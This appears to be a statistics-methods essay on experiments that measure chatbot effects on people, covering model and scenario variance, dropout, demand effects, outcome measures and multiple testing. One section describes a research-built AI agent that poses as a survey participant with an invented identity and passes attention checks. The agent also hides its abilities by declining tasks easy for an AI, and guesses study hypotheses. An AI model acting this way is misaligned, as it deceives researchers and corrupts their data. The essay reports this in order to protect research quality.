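Here σ is the standard deviation among people, and σm is the standard deviation of the average outcome each model produces, among models trained the same way. The table gives the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, for σ = 1 and σm = 0.15.

| | 400 people per arm | 40,000 people per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring differences between models | 0.07 | 0.01 |
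| One model per arm | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Ten models per arm | 0.10 | 0.07 |

With one model per arm, recruiting a hundred times as many people barely improves the estimate. Ten models per arm and 400 people give a much better estimate than one model per arm and 40,000 people.

Ignoring σm also produces false discoveries. Suppose training for warmth has no effect on average. Researchers who use the standard error of 0.07 will call any difference beyond about 0.14 SD significant. With one model per arm, differences that large will occur 54% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Forster and Dickinson found a similar problem in simulated experiments on language, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that ignored one source of variation gave at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

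The value of 0.15 is an assumption, but limited evidence supports it. Before their main trial, Velez and colleagues had people discuss basic income with one of two models that were trying to change their minds. DeepSeek V3.2 moved people by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD. After a rough allowance for chance, that gap corresponds to a σm of about 0.15. Two models are far too few for a reliable estimate, though, and models from different companies probably differ more than repeated runs of the same training.

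An experiment with one model per arm gives no information about σm, so it can't validly test the effect of a kind of training. Two models per arm are only slightly better, because the 95% interval then has to extend 4.3 standard errors either way instead of about two.

Researchers can make the comparison more precise by starting each pair of arms from the same base model. This cancels out differences between the base models and leaves only differences in how much the training changes each one. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did this in their tests of warmth training, comparing each of five models with a warmer version of itself. If the effect of training varies by 0.1 SD from one base model to another, an experiment with five such pairs and 400 people per arm would have a standard error of about 0.08 SD. Repeating the training on a single base model would account for chance differences between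 training runs, but wouldn't show whether the same training works on other models.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If OpenAI wants to know whether to replace one version of ChatGPT with another, only those two versions matter, and the standard error of 0.07 is correct. It is not correct if a researcher uses the same comparison to say what preference training does in general. Dalmiere and colleagues, for example, tested one model after each stage of training, so their 0.30 SD is the difference between two particular models. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models, so their conclusions about scale have a broader basis.

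### Scenarios as a sample

The same reasoning applies to the quarrels, purchases or policies that people discuss. If every scenario appears in both arms and each person gets one, the standard error is

√(σs² / S + 2σ² / n)

where S is the number of scenarios and σs is how much the effect varies between them. Take σs = 0.2, σ = 1 and n = 400. Four scenarios give a standard error of 0.12, and 60 give 0.08. With four scenarios, the standard error can't fall below 0.10 however many people take part, so the chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2 SD is at most about a half. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, showed that designs in which every participant responds to the same stimuli typically have a ceiling of this kind, which can be low.

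Too few scenarios can also lead researchers to misinterpret an effect. Suppose flattery matters more in a quarrel about an inheritance than in one about washing-up, and the researchers conclude that it matters more when the stakes are high. The quarrels also differ in who is involved, how long ago they happened and how obvious the fault is, and any of these could explain the result. Wells and Windschitl (1999) recommend stimulus sampling, which means using several examples of each category, whenever the examples might differ.

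Cheng and colleagues used the same four Reddit quarrels in two of their experiments. The effects were large, so similar quarrels would probably have produced effects in the same direction, but four are too few to give a reliable average for all quarrels. In their third experiment, each participant discussed a quarrel of their own, so the ordinary standard error already covered the differences between quarrels. However, the researchers couldn't choose the quarrels or judge who was at fault.

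Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, spread 1,500 British adults across 60 policy issues. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label, 13.1 among those who saw a label saying that they were talking to an AI, and 6.3 among those who saw the label together with the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions.

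The main analysis allowed attitudes to move more on some issues than on others, but assumed that revealing the purpose had the same effect on every issue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also estimated that effect separately for each issue, and found that revealing the purpose reduced persuasion on all 60. This is reassuring, although their method pulls each issue's estimate towards the average, which makes the issues look more alike. They also chose issues where Hackenburg and colleagues had found strong effects, so the results apply to issues on which people are fairly easy to persuade.

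A later team that reused the same scenarios would also reproduce any peculiarities in them. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Judd and Kenny, 2015) argues that a replication needs new scenarios as well as new people, and often more scenarios than the original. The same advice would apply to models.

### People who drop out

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but the people who finish may differ between groups. A chatbot that criticises people may drive away those who can't bear criticism, leaving people who were already more willing to apologise.

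In an invented experiment, researchers assign 1,000 people to a neutral chatbot and 1,000 to a flattering one. With the neutral chatbot, 900 people finish and 50% of them would apologise. With the flattering chatbot, 840 finish and 44% of them would apologise. Flattery seems to reduce the share who would apologise by 6 percentage points, but 60 more people finished with the neutral chatbot, and the researchers can't tell which 60 would have left if the chatbot had flattered them.

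The economist David Lee devised a way to calculate how much this could matter. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, was studying an American job-training programme. Wages are observable only for people with jobs, and the programme may have affected who had one. Applied to the example, the method has three steps:

1. Remove 60 people from the 900, so that the same share of each arm remains.
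2. To get the smallest possible effect, assume that all 60 would apologise. That leaves 390 of 840 people, or 46.4%, and the difference falls to 2.4 points.
3. To get the largest, assume that none of them would. That leaves 450 of 840, or 53.6%, and the difference rises to 9.6 points.

The effect may therefore lie between 2.4 and 9.6 points. This range, known as Lee bounds, applies to people who would finish the study whichever chatbot they were given. It doesn't account for sampling error, which is large enough here that the true effect could still be zero.

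The method also assumes that the assignment affects dropout in only one direction, meaning everyone who would finish with the flattering chatbot would also finish with the neutral one. If some people quit because the neutral chatbot bores them and others because the flattering one irritates them, the bounds may be wrong. Without any such assumption, the researchers would have to allow for every possible answer from the 260 missing people. The effect on all 2,000 could then be anything from an 18-point reduction in apologies to an 8-point increase.

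Preventing unequal dropout is better than correcting for it. Velez and colleagues ran their chatbot for four weeks before assigning anyone to an arm, then assigned only people who had been active. People who lost interest before assignment could not make the arms differ, though the results apply only to people willing to keep using the chatbot. At the end of the trial, 81% of each arm answered the survey. Arms can lose different kinds of people even at the same rate, so the researchers also compared respondents across arms on 20 characteristics recorded beforehand, and found no sign that this had happened.

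Researchers can create the same problem by excluding people after assignment. For example, if they exclude anyone who fails a question about what the chatbot said, they may lose more people from the group whose chatbot is harder to follow.

### People who barely use the assigned model

Other participants stay in the study but rarely encounter the behaviour the researchers wanted to test. In the study by Velez and colleagues, 40% of the people assigned to the quietly persuasive chatbot never had a conversation in which basic income came up.

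Leaving those people out would undo the random assignment, because the control group also contains people who never discuss such topics. The standard solution is intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone by the arm they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. The 0.034 SD is an estimate of this kind. A company or regulator would want this estimate when considering a change to a chatbot's instructions, because ordinary users may not raise the topic either.

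To estimate the effect on people who did receive the persuasion, researchers can divide the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in how many people received it:

effect on those who received it = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The assignment led to a rise of 51 percentage points in the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Velez and colleagues estimate the effect on people who had such a conversation because of the assignment, called the complier average causal effect, at 0.068 SD. This is less than a fifth of the 0.36 SD from one openly persuasive conversation, so low exposure alone can't explain why the quiet chatbot had so little effect.

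As in the praise example, the division is valid only if the assignment changed attitudes through those conversations alone. Some participants saw a mention of basic income that didn't clearly argue the assigned side. If such mentions also changed their minds, the true effect of the clear arguments would be smaller than 0.068.

The calculation is harder when each group is given a different chatbot and people choose how much to use it. Lonely people may stop using a cold chatbot but keep using a warm one. The remaining users of the two chatbots then differ, and no single percentage describes how many people "received the treatment". The intention-to-treat comparison is still valid, as long as the researchers also measure outcomes for people who stopped using their chatbot.

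A study needs many more participants when some of them don't use the model they are assigned. If only half of the people in an arm receive a treatment that changes attitudes by 0.36 SD, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.18 SD, and the required sample rises from 121 to about 485 per arm.

### People who guess the purpose

Participants may work out what the researchers hope to find and try to help. Psychologists call the resulting bias a demand effect. It distorts a comparison only if it differs between the arms. If everyone exaggerates their willingness to apologise by the same amount, the exaggeration cancels out.

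Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what the researchers expected. On average, this made no detectable difference to the results, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis did not consistently change them. Mummolo and Peterson point out that most participants see only one arm, so they would have to imagine the others before they could help confirm the hypothesis.

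Other evidence gives more reason to worry about experimenter demand. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, encouraged people to give certain answers in 11 standard tasks and used their reactions to set limits on how far demand could distort a result, which averaged 0.13 SD. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 estimates from 52 studies and found that hints about the hypothesis moved answers towards it by 0.21 SD on average. In a new study, the effect could plausibly be anything from −0.46 to +0.89 SD, where a negative figure means that answers moved away from the hypothesis.

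*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports three experiments with 2,254 people, which again found no evidence of these effects. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that their likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

That seems right for large effects. A bias of 0.13 SD is too small to produce the 0.36 SD that Velez and colleagues found for an openly persuasive conversation, but it is almost four times their 0.034 SD. Design also affects the risk. Someone who talks to a single chatbot can hardly know that others got a more flattering one, whereas each person in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment used both chatbots and could compare them. People who rate a policy, hear an argument for it and immediately rate it again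 can also easily guess what the study is about.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment can't separate real resistance to persuasion from a wish to help the researchers. Learning that the chatbot was trying to persuade them halved how much people changed their minds. If they had wanted to please the researchers by being persuaded, it should have increased the change. But they may have guessed that the researchers were testing the warning, and reported a smaller change to show that it worked.

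It does show that information about a chatbot's purpose can greatly change its effect, so a consent form that reveals the purpose may do the same. Using the same form in every arm keeps the comparison fair, but the result then applies to people who have been warned. Velez and colleagues' participants, for example, knew they might encounter persuasive information.

Participants may give the answers they think the researchers want, which is called experimenter demand. Researchers can measure how much this could affect their own experiment by adding de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's treatments. In each arm, some participants are told that the researchers expect higher answers, and others that the researchers expect lower ones. If the chatbot still has an effect when these hints push answers in the opposite direction, demand is an unlikely explanation.

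### People who answer with AI

Many of these experiments recruit online, where some participants now have AI write their answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete a whole survey by itself. It had an invented age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers, and made plausible typing mistakes. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It also hid its abilities by declining almost all of the tasks that would be easy for an AI but hard for a person.

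The agent could often guess a study's purpose after seeing only one arm. Westwood gave it one of two versions of an experiment about support for a military strike, and it identified the purpose in 85% of trials with one version and 96% with the other. Mummolo and Peterson found human participants poor at adjusting their answers to what researchers wanted, but an AI agent may be much better at it.

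Contamination by agents can either shrink or inflate the estimated effect. If 16% of each arm consists of agents whose answers don't depend on the assigned chatbot, an effect of 0.36 SD shrinks to about 0.30. If only 5% are agents, but they guess the hypothesis and answer one SD higher in one arm than in the other, they add 0.05 SD to the estimate, which is enough to produce a result larger than 0.034 SD when the true effect is zero.

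Showing that an agent can complete a survey does not show that many agents do. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases: people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that join a survey company's panel and keep up a false identity without human help. Westwood had demonstrated only the second. An agent of the third kind would also have to pass identity checks and build up a credible history. One author of the reply works for the recruitment website Prolific, and another has advised it.

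Prolific then funded its own test, which Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported in April 2026. The company's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a trial run, it had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and had not let outsiders test the detector. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings. Its lead author, Andrew Gordon, told Retraction Watch that things were changing too fast to predict even a couple of months ahead, so these rates may already be out of date.

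Attempts to detect AI agents by their behaviour have also gone wrong. A group led by Van der Stigchel suggested that odd response times in one of its datasets were a sign of bots. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, replied that unusual response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the group accepted that its evidence had been insufficient but still considered such studies vulnerable. Some apparent bots are people committing fraud. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman traced apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money.

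People who get help from AI are a more common problem. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with such a question, and some of their answers were obviously AI-written. People can copy a question without using AI, so 45% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

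This kind of help matters most when the outcome is a piece of writing. Cheng and colleagues asked people to write to the other person in a quarrel and counted the apologies. If participants had used ChatGPT to write these messages, it might have produced much the same apology in both arms, hiding any effect of the earlier advice.

A few researchers ask people directly whether they used AI. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) describes an experiment that excluded 26 of 1,045 recruits (2.5%) who admitted using AI, under rules set in advance. That is far below the 34% in the other survey, but the tasks differed, and people may have kept quiet for fear of losing their pay. Blocking copy and paste and adding tests that are hard for software can help, though Westwood notes that commercial services sell ways to defeat such tests. Velez and colleagues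 avoided survey panels and emailed registered voters, each with a single-use code. This makes professional survey-takers less likely, but the team sent 4.97 million invitations to enrol 4,423 people.

### Preregistration and many outcomes

Researchers make many decisions that can change a result, such as whom to exclude and how to score an answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's estimate of how far a chatbot brings people together fell by about a third when they scored three of their 30 tasks differently. Researchers who make such choices after seeing the data may settle on the version they like, even unintentionally. Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand, so readers can see which choices came later.

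Velez and colleagues registered their plan after assigning participants but before collecting any outcomes, and they list six departures from it. Some don't harm the comparison. For example, halfway through, they gave every arm new features that encouraged conversations about the economy, because the persuasive chatbot had too few opportunities to persuade. This change can't by itself have favoured one arm, but the 0.034 SD comes from a chatbot that had help starting those conversations.

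They also cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, because the first had found only a small effect. That was a reasonable way to save money, but it meant they couldn't say whether either kind of persuasion lasted. The larger effect of 0.36 SD would have been well worth following up.

Velez and colleagues registered a one-sided test of the main result in advance, and it gave p = 0.025. The ordinary 95% interval, which allows for effects in both directions, runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. If they had chosen the one-sided test after seeing the data, readers would have had good reason to discount the claim that the result was significant.

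Measuring many outcomes also makes false discoveries more likely. If a chatbot has no effect on anything and the researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false discovery. Two common corrections start by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false discovery in the whole set below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of announced findings that are false. The table shows both methods applied to four invented results.

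| Outcome | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Willingness to apologise | 0.015 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| Trust in the chatbot | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| Time spent chatting | 0.200 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, the first three results count as significant. Holm's method goes down the list and stops at the first p-value above its threshold, so only two remain significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the last p-value below its threshold and accepts that result and every one above it in the list, so all three remain significant. Holm's method suits an experiment in which a single false claim would do harm, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for results to test again.

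Such a correction can leave a result barely significant. People with the quietly persuasive chatbot gave it higher ratings for trying to persuade them, by 0.13 SD. This result has a p-value of about 0.005 on its own, but it was one of nine ratings, and Holm's correction raised the p-value to 0.049.

When a result isn't significant, an equivalence test can show whether the data rule out a meaningful effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used one for the label that identified the chatbot as AI. They decided in advance to treat any effect under 3.7 points, in either direction, as practically nothing. The estimated difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so the test ruled out effects of 3.7 points or more. That limit was generous, at almost 30% of the 12.6 points by which the unlabelled chatbot moved people. But the interval is well within the limit, and it suggests that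 the label reduced persuasion by no more than about a sixth.

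## Measuring attitudes, intentions and actions

In most of the experiments so far, participants answered by choosing a number on a scale, but developers and regulators usually want to know what people go on to do. Researchers can also measure several things between the two. The table orders the measures by how close they come to action, using the earlier example of the person who has damaged a friend's laptop.

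| Outcome | Example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | "How much of the blame is yours, from 1 to 7?" | Whether the person would do anything about it |
| Stated intention | "How likely are you to offer to pay?" | Cost, forgetfulness and lack of opportunity |
| Written message | A draft message to the friend | That the person would never send it, or that an AI wrote it |
| Choice with money at stake | Giving up part of a study bonus towards the repair | That the sum is small, or that the person doubts the choice is real |
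| Observed conduct | A payment to the friend within a month | The person's reasons, and anything the researchers have no record of |

Actions depend on many things besides a chatbot, so effects on them are often smaller and researchers need more people to detect them. Measures of action aren't always better, though. To find out whether a chatbot makes people feel lonely, researchers have to ask them. Signing a real petition is an action, but it takes only a minute, and signing one during a paid survey is weak evidence of who would march in the street.

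### From a changed intention to a changed action

Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people were to mend a quarrel, but not whether they did. Psychologists have studied the gap between intention and behaviour for decades. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 SD and behaviour by 0.36 SD.

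This ratio gives a rough estimate of what the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues would mean for conduct:

1. Willingness to repair was 0.49 points lower after the affirming conversation than after the disapproving one. The width of the confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.135. With 400 people per arm, the standard deviation is therefore about 0.135 ÷ √(2/400) = 1.9 points, and the effect is 0.49 ÷ 1.9 = 0.26 SD.
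2. If behaviour changes by 0.36 ÷ 0.66 = 0.55 times as much as intentions, the effect on conduct is 0.26 × 0.55 = 0.14 SD.
3. By the usual formula for sample size, detecting 0.14 SD takes 15.7 ÷ 0.14² ≈ 800 people per arm.

If half of the people would otherwise apologise, 0.14 SD is about 7 percentage points, so 43% would apologise instead of 50%. That difference would matter across millions of quarrels, but an experiment of the original size would probably not detect it. The estimate is also very uncertain. An experiment would need about 3,900 people per arm if the original effect were 0.22 points, the low end of its confidence interval, and about 340 if it were 0.75 points, the high end.

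The calculation assumes that behaviour changes in proportion to intentions, that apologies respond to intentions as the behaviours in those 47 experiments did, and that the effect lasts until the person has a chance to apologise. The true ratio may be higher than 0.55, because Webb and Sheeran selected experiments in which the treatment had significantly changed intentions, and chance is more likely to have exaggerated the change in such experiments. But some of the treatments may also have changed behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching people a skill, in which case a conversation that changed only intentions would change behaviour less than the ratio implies.

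Intentions predict behaviour well, but this does not show how much behaviour would change if someone changed the intentions, as Sheeran and Webb (2016) point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*. In *Video-based messages to reduce COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and nudge vaccination intentions*, researchers asked people in early 2021 how willing they were to get vaccinated and followed them up in May. Of those who had been hesitant, 13.2% reported having had a vaccine, compared with 75.0% of those who had been willing. But the willing people may also have been older or had a clinic nearby, which could explain some of the difference.

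In *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested text messages meant to make people want a COVID-19 booster, for example by explaining how it differed from earlier vaccines. The messages increased stated intentions in an online experiment with 1,774 people. In a trial with 159,195 patients of a Californian health system, they produced no detectable increase in vaccinations over a simple reminder. In an earlier study, *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, inviting patients to claim a dose that was already theirs increased vaccinations but not stated intentions, while adding a video slightly increased intentions but not vaccinations.

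However, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared 22 ways of varying a persuasive message across 317 studies, and found that their relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The vaccine trials are consistent with this, since a pattern can hold on average and fail for particular messages. If researchers have only ratings, it is still reasonable to guess that the version with better ratings would change behaviour more, but several recent AI experiments that measured both outcomes show how that guess can go wrong.

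### Trusted advisers and unchanged donations

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's choice. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

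People rated the AI far above the human advisers. It scored 0.98 SD higher for being rational, 0.92 SD higher for being trustworthy and 0.91 SD higher for giving convincing advice. It wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for a human adviser, and affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47%. Yet the donations were similar:

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
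|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

The simplest explanation is that the AI and human advisers recommended the same thing. When they suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for humans. People can find one adviser much more convincing than another and still act the same way if both give the same advice. The results don't contradict each other, because participants were rating the adviser, not the case for donating to fight malaria. The results would mislead only someone who used trust in an adviser to measure its influence.

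The AI's recommendations also depended on the conversation. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision directly to the model, it donated the full £97 all 20 times. Someone who had tested only the model would have expected the AI to make people much more generous.

The experiment cannot rule out an effect of AI advice on giving. With about 141 people per arm, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly £8. The interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from about £10 less with AI advice to £1 more, so the AI could have cut donations by a third. The researchers' Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence that this difference was zero, and somewhat better evidence, about five to one, that the two kinds of advice had the same effect.

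The comparison with no advice has another weakness. Only people who were going to get advice were first asked how much they were inclined to give, while the others went straight to a final decision. Asking people about a choice can change it, so the difference between these arms may be partly due to the question. Asking everyone this question would have avoided the problem.

### Raising money and collecting signatures

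In other experiments, AI changed what people did with real money. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6, or an AI on an unrelated topic, and could then donate any part of a £1 study bonus to the charity.

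The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p (interval 1.5p to 11.6p) and the AI by 21.3p (16.6p to 26.0p). The AI's effect was about three times as large, but it need not have raised three times as much money. If people gave 30p without any appeal, for example, they would give about 37p to the canvassers and 51p to the AI, or 1.4 times as much. The difference of 14.7p (11.3p to 18.1p) is a better guide than the ratio of the effects, which is also imprecise because the canvassers' effect is so uncertain.

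AI advice made no clear difference to the malaria donations, but the AI giving that advice had not been told to favour donating, whereas the fundraising AI had been told to ask for money and explain what a donation would achieve.

AI also had a larger effect than canvassers on both attitudes and donations, but the ratio was larger for donations. In a separate experiment on political attitudes, canvassers moved people by 6.9 points out of 100 and AI moved them by 12.8, less than twice as far. The two experiments differed in topic, instructions and mix of models, so the larger ratio for donations may have little to do with whether the experiment measured attitudes or actions.

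To find out why AI was more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down and shortened its replies. They compared it with elite debaters who had practised against it and studied transcripts of their own earlier attempts. Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly and beat the debaters by 4.1 points. When it wrote about 55 words and took 92 seconds, as the debaters had, the difference was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This is good evidence that the quantity of text matters for attitudes, though the limits changed speed and length together, so either could be responsible.

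The researchers didn't slow the AI down when it was raising money, and experiments with petitions give a reason to doubt that the same explanation applies. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, models tried to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Among the eight strategies in the second study, providing facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies added 23.7 points. In the first study, conditions in which people felt they had learned more also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but they didn't produce more signatures (−0.15).

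One explanation is that the two outcomes depend on different people. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among those who didn't already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did. Suppose 100 people rate their support from 0 to 10 and sign only if it is at least 8. Forty start at 3, forty at 7 and twenty at 9. Facts that move the first forty from 3 to 5 would raise average support by 0.8 points but add no signatures. A chatbot that makes signing feel more urgent could instead lower the threshold for signing from 8 to 7. Average support would stay the same, but 60 people would sign instead of 20.

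That fits the results, although the researchers found the pattern in an exploratory analysis. Another reason the correlations were low is that the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, and some of that difference was chance, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict.

Effects can also differ from one action to another. In the first petition study, people gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition than the control group did. They could also raise money for it by clicking up to 100 times, but they made only 2.3 more clicks than that group. The effect on clicks was no longer significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

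The fundraising effect faded too. Hackenburg and colleagues offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later and detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

### Behaviour that depends on the topic

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured belief and two kinds of commitment across three topics. They assigned 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either to talk to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or to read cards that favoured one side. In one AI arm, they also instructed the model to use manipulative techniques. The table shows results for the AI arms relative to the cards.

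| Topic | Belief | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more | Signed a petition more often | No detectable difference in donations |
| Investment | Changed more | No detectable difference in asking for a financial adviser | Invested a bonus more often |
| Food supplements | Mixed results | No detectable difference in asking for a health adviser | No detectable difference in paying for a trial |

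The last column, which covers commitments with money, shows the weakest results for every topic except investment. Investment is probably an exception because the measures differ in more than whether they involve money. Someone whom an AI has just convinced of an investment plan has less reason to ask for a human adviser, so a successful conversation could reduce those requests. Putting the bonus into the plan is a more direct test of whether people believe in it.

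The petition result has a different problem, because part of the apparent effect on signing may just be the effect on belief counted again. Akbulut and colleagues showed each person a petition that matched their final opinion, but counted only signatures on petitions that matched the AI's goal. Anyone the AI failed to persuade therefore saw the opposite petition and couldn't add to the count. Offering everyone the same petition would have separated the two effects.

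The researchers invented the charities, funds and supplements, so none of the money went where participants thought it would. They revealed this at the end. A fictitious choice can be as informative as a real one if people believe it is real, but anyone who becomes suspicious is answering a hypothetical question. Maier and colleagues told participants that their study involved no deception, which gives people more reason to take the choice seriously. Even so, only 64% of the people advised by a human believed that their adviser was human.

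### Beliefs people would not post

A written message shows what people would say to others, which can differ from what they privately believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for it or against it. The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. People also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it.

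In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After an AI had argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 had argued for it, that share rose by only 8.8 points, and after Grok 4 by 8.5, both just short of statistical significance. With Gemini 3 Pro there was no detectable change. All three models had substantially increased belief. (GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and often argued against them instead.)

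Costello and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The difference appeared even among people whose beliefs had not moved in the AI's direction, so it can't be explained only by how well each AI persuaded them.

But the experiment had no group that wrote two posts without discussing the theory in between. Suppose that thinking about the subject for ten minutes makes people more cautious and reduces supportive posts by 8 points, whatever the AI argues. If the arguments changed posting by another 16 points in either direction, the totals would be −24 and +8, close to the actual results. The arguments for and against would then be equally effective, and the asymmetry would come from the added caution. In earlier studies of this kind, people who talked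 to an AI about something else hardly changed their beliefs, but that doesn't show whether their posts would change.

For someone worried about false claims spreading online, the fact that nobody posted anything matters more than the source of the asymmetry, which may not matter much. The researchers asked for imaginary posts for ethical reasons, and each person's stated chance of sharing one is only an intention.

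### Asking people later what they did

Researchers have to ask people about much of what they do after talking to a chatbot, because it leaves no record that researchers can obtain. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, did this in a trial with 2,302 British adults. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered questions about what had happened since.

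Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The difference of 16 points is the effect of the assigned topic on what people reported. It doesn't measure how many people changed what they did because of the AI.

Suppose an AI tells 100 people to see a doctor. If 50 of them were going to anyway and 25 more go because of the advice, 75% can truthfully report following it, although it changed the behaviour of only 25%. The hobby group can't show how many would have gone anyway, because it got different suggestions, perhaps to try a new recipe. Researchers could instead ask everyone in both groups, without mentioning the AI, whether they had done specific things such as seeing a doctor or applying for a job. The difference between the groups' answers would then estimate how much the conversations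 changed each kind of behaviour.

People may also misremember whether they followed advice, or be more reluctant to admit ignoring it when it concerned their health than when it concerned a hobby. Checking even a small random sample of answers against medical or purchase records would indicate how accurate the rest are.

Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that the advice made people happier than talking about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower, by 0.09 units, on a combined measure of well-being. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 units (interval −0.07 to 0.04). The trial had no group that went without a conversation, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation helped.

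Participants who said they had followed the advice felt better, but this was just as true in the hobby group. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better later.

Giving the model details about randomly chosen participants raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly.

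### Grading written outcomes with a model

Researchers have to score messages, posts and conversations before they can compare the arms of an experiment. When a language model does the scoring, they usually check some of its scores against a person's.

Simple agreement can be flattering. If 90% of messages contain an apology, a grader that answers "apology" every time is right 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

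κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

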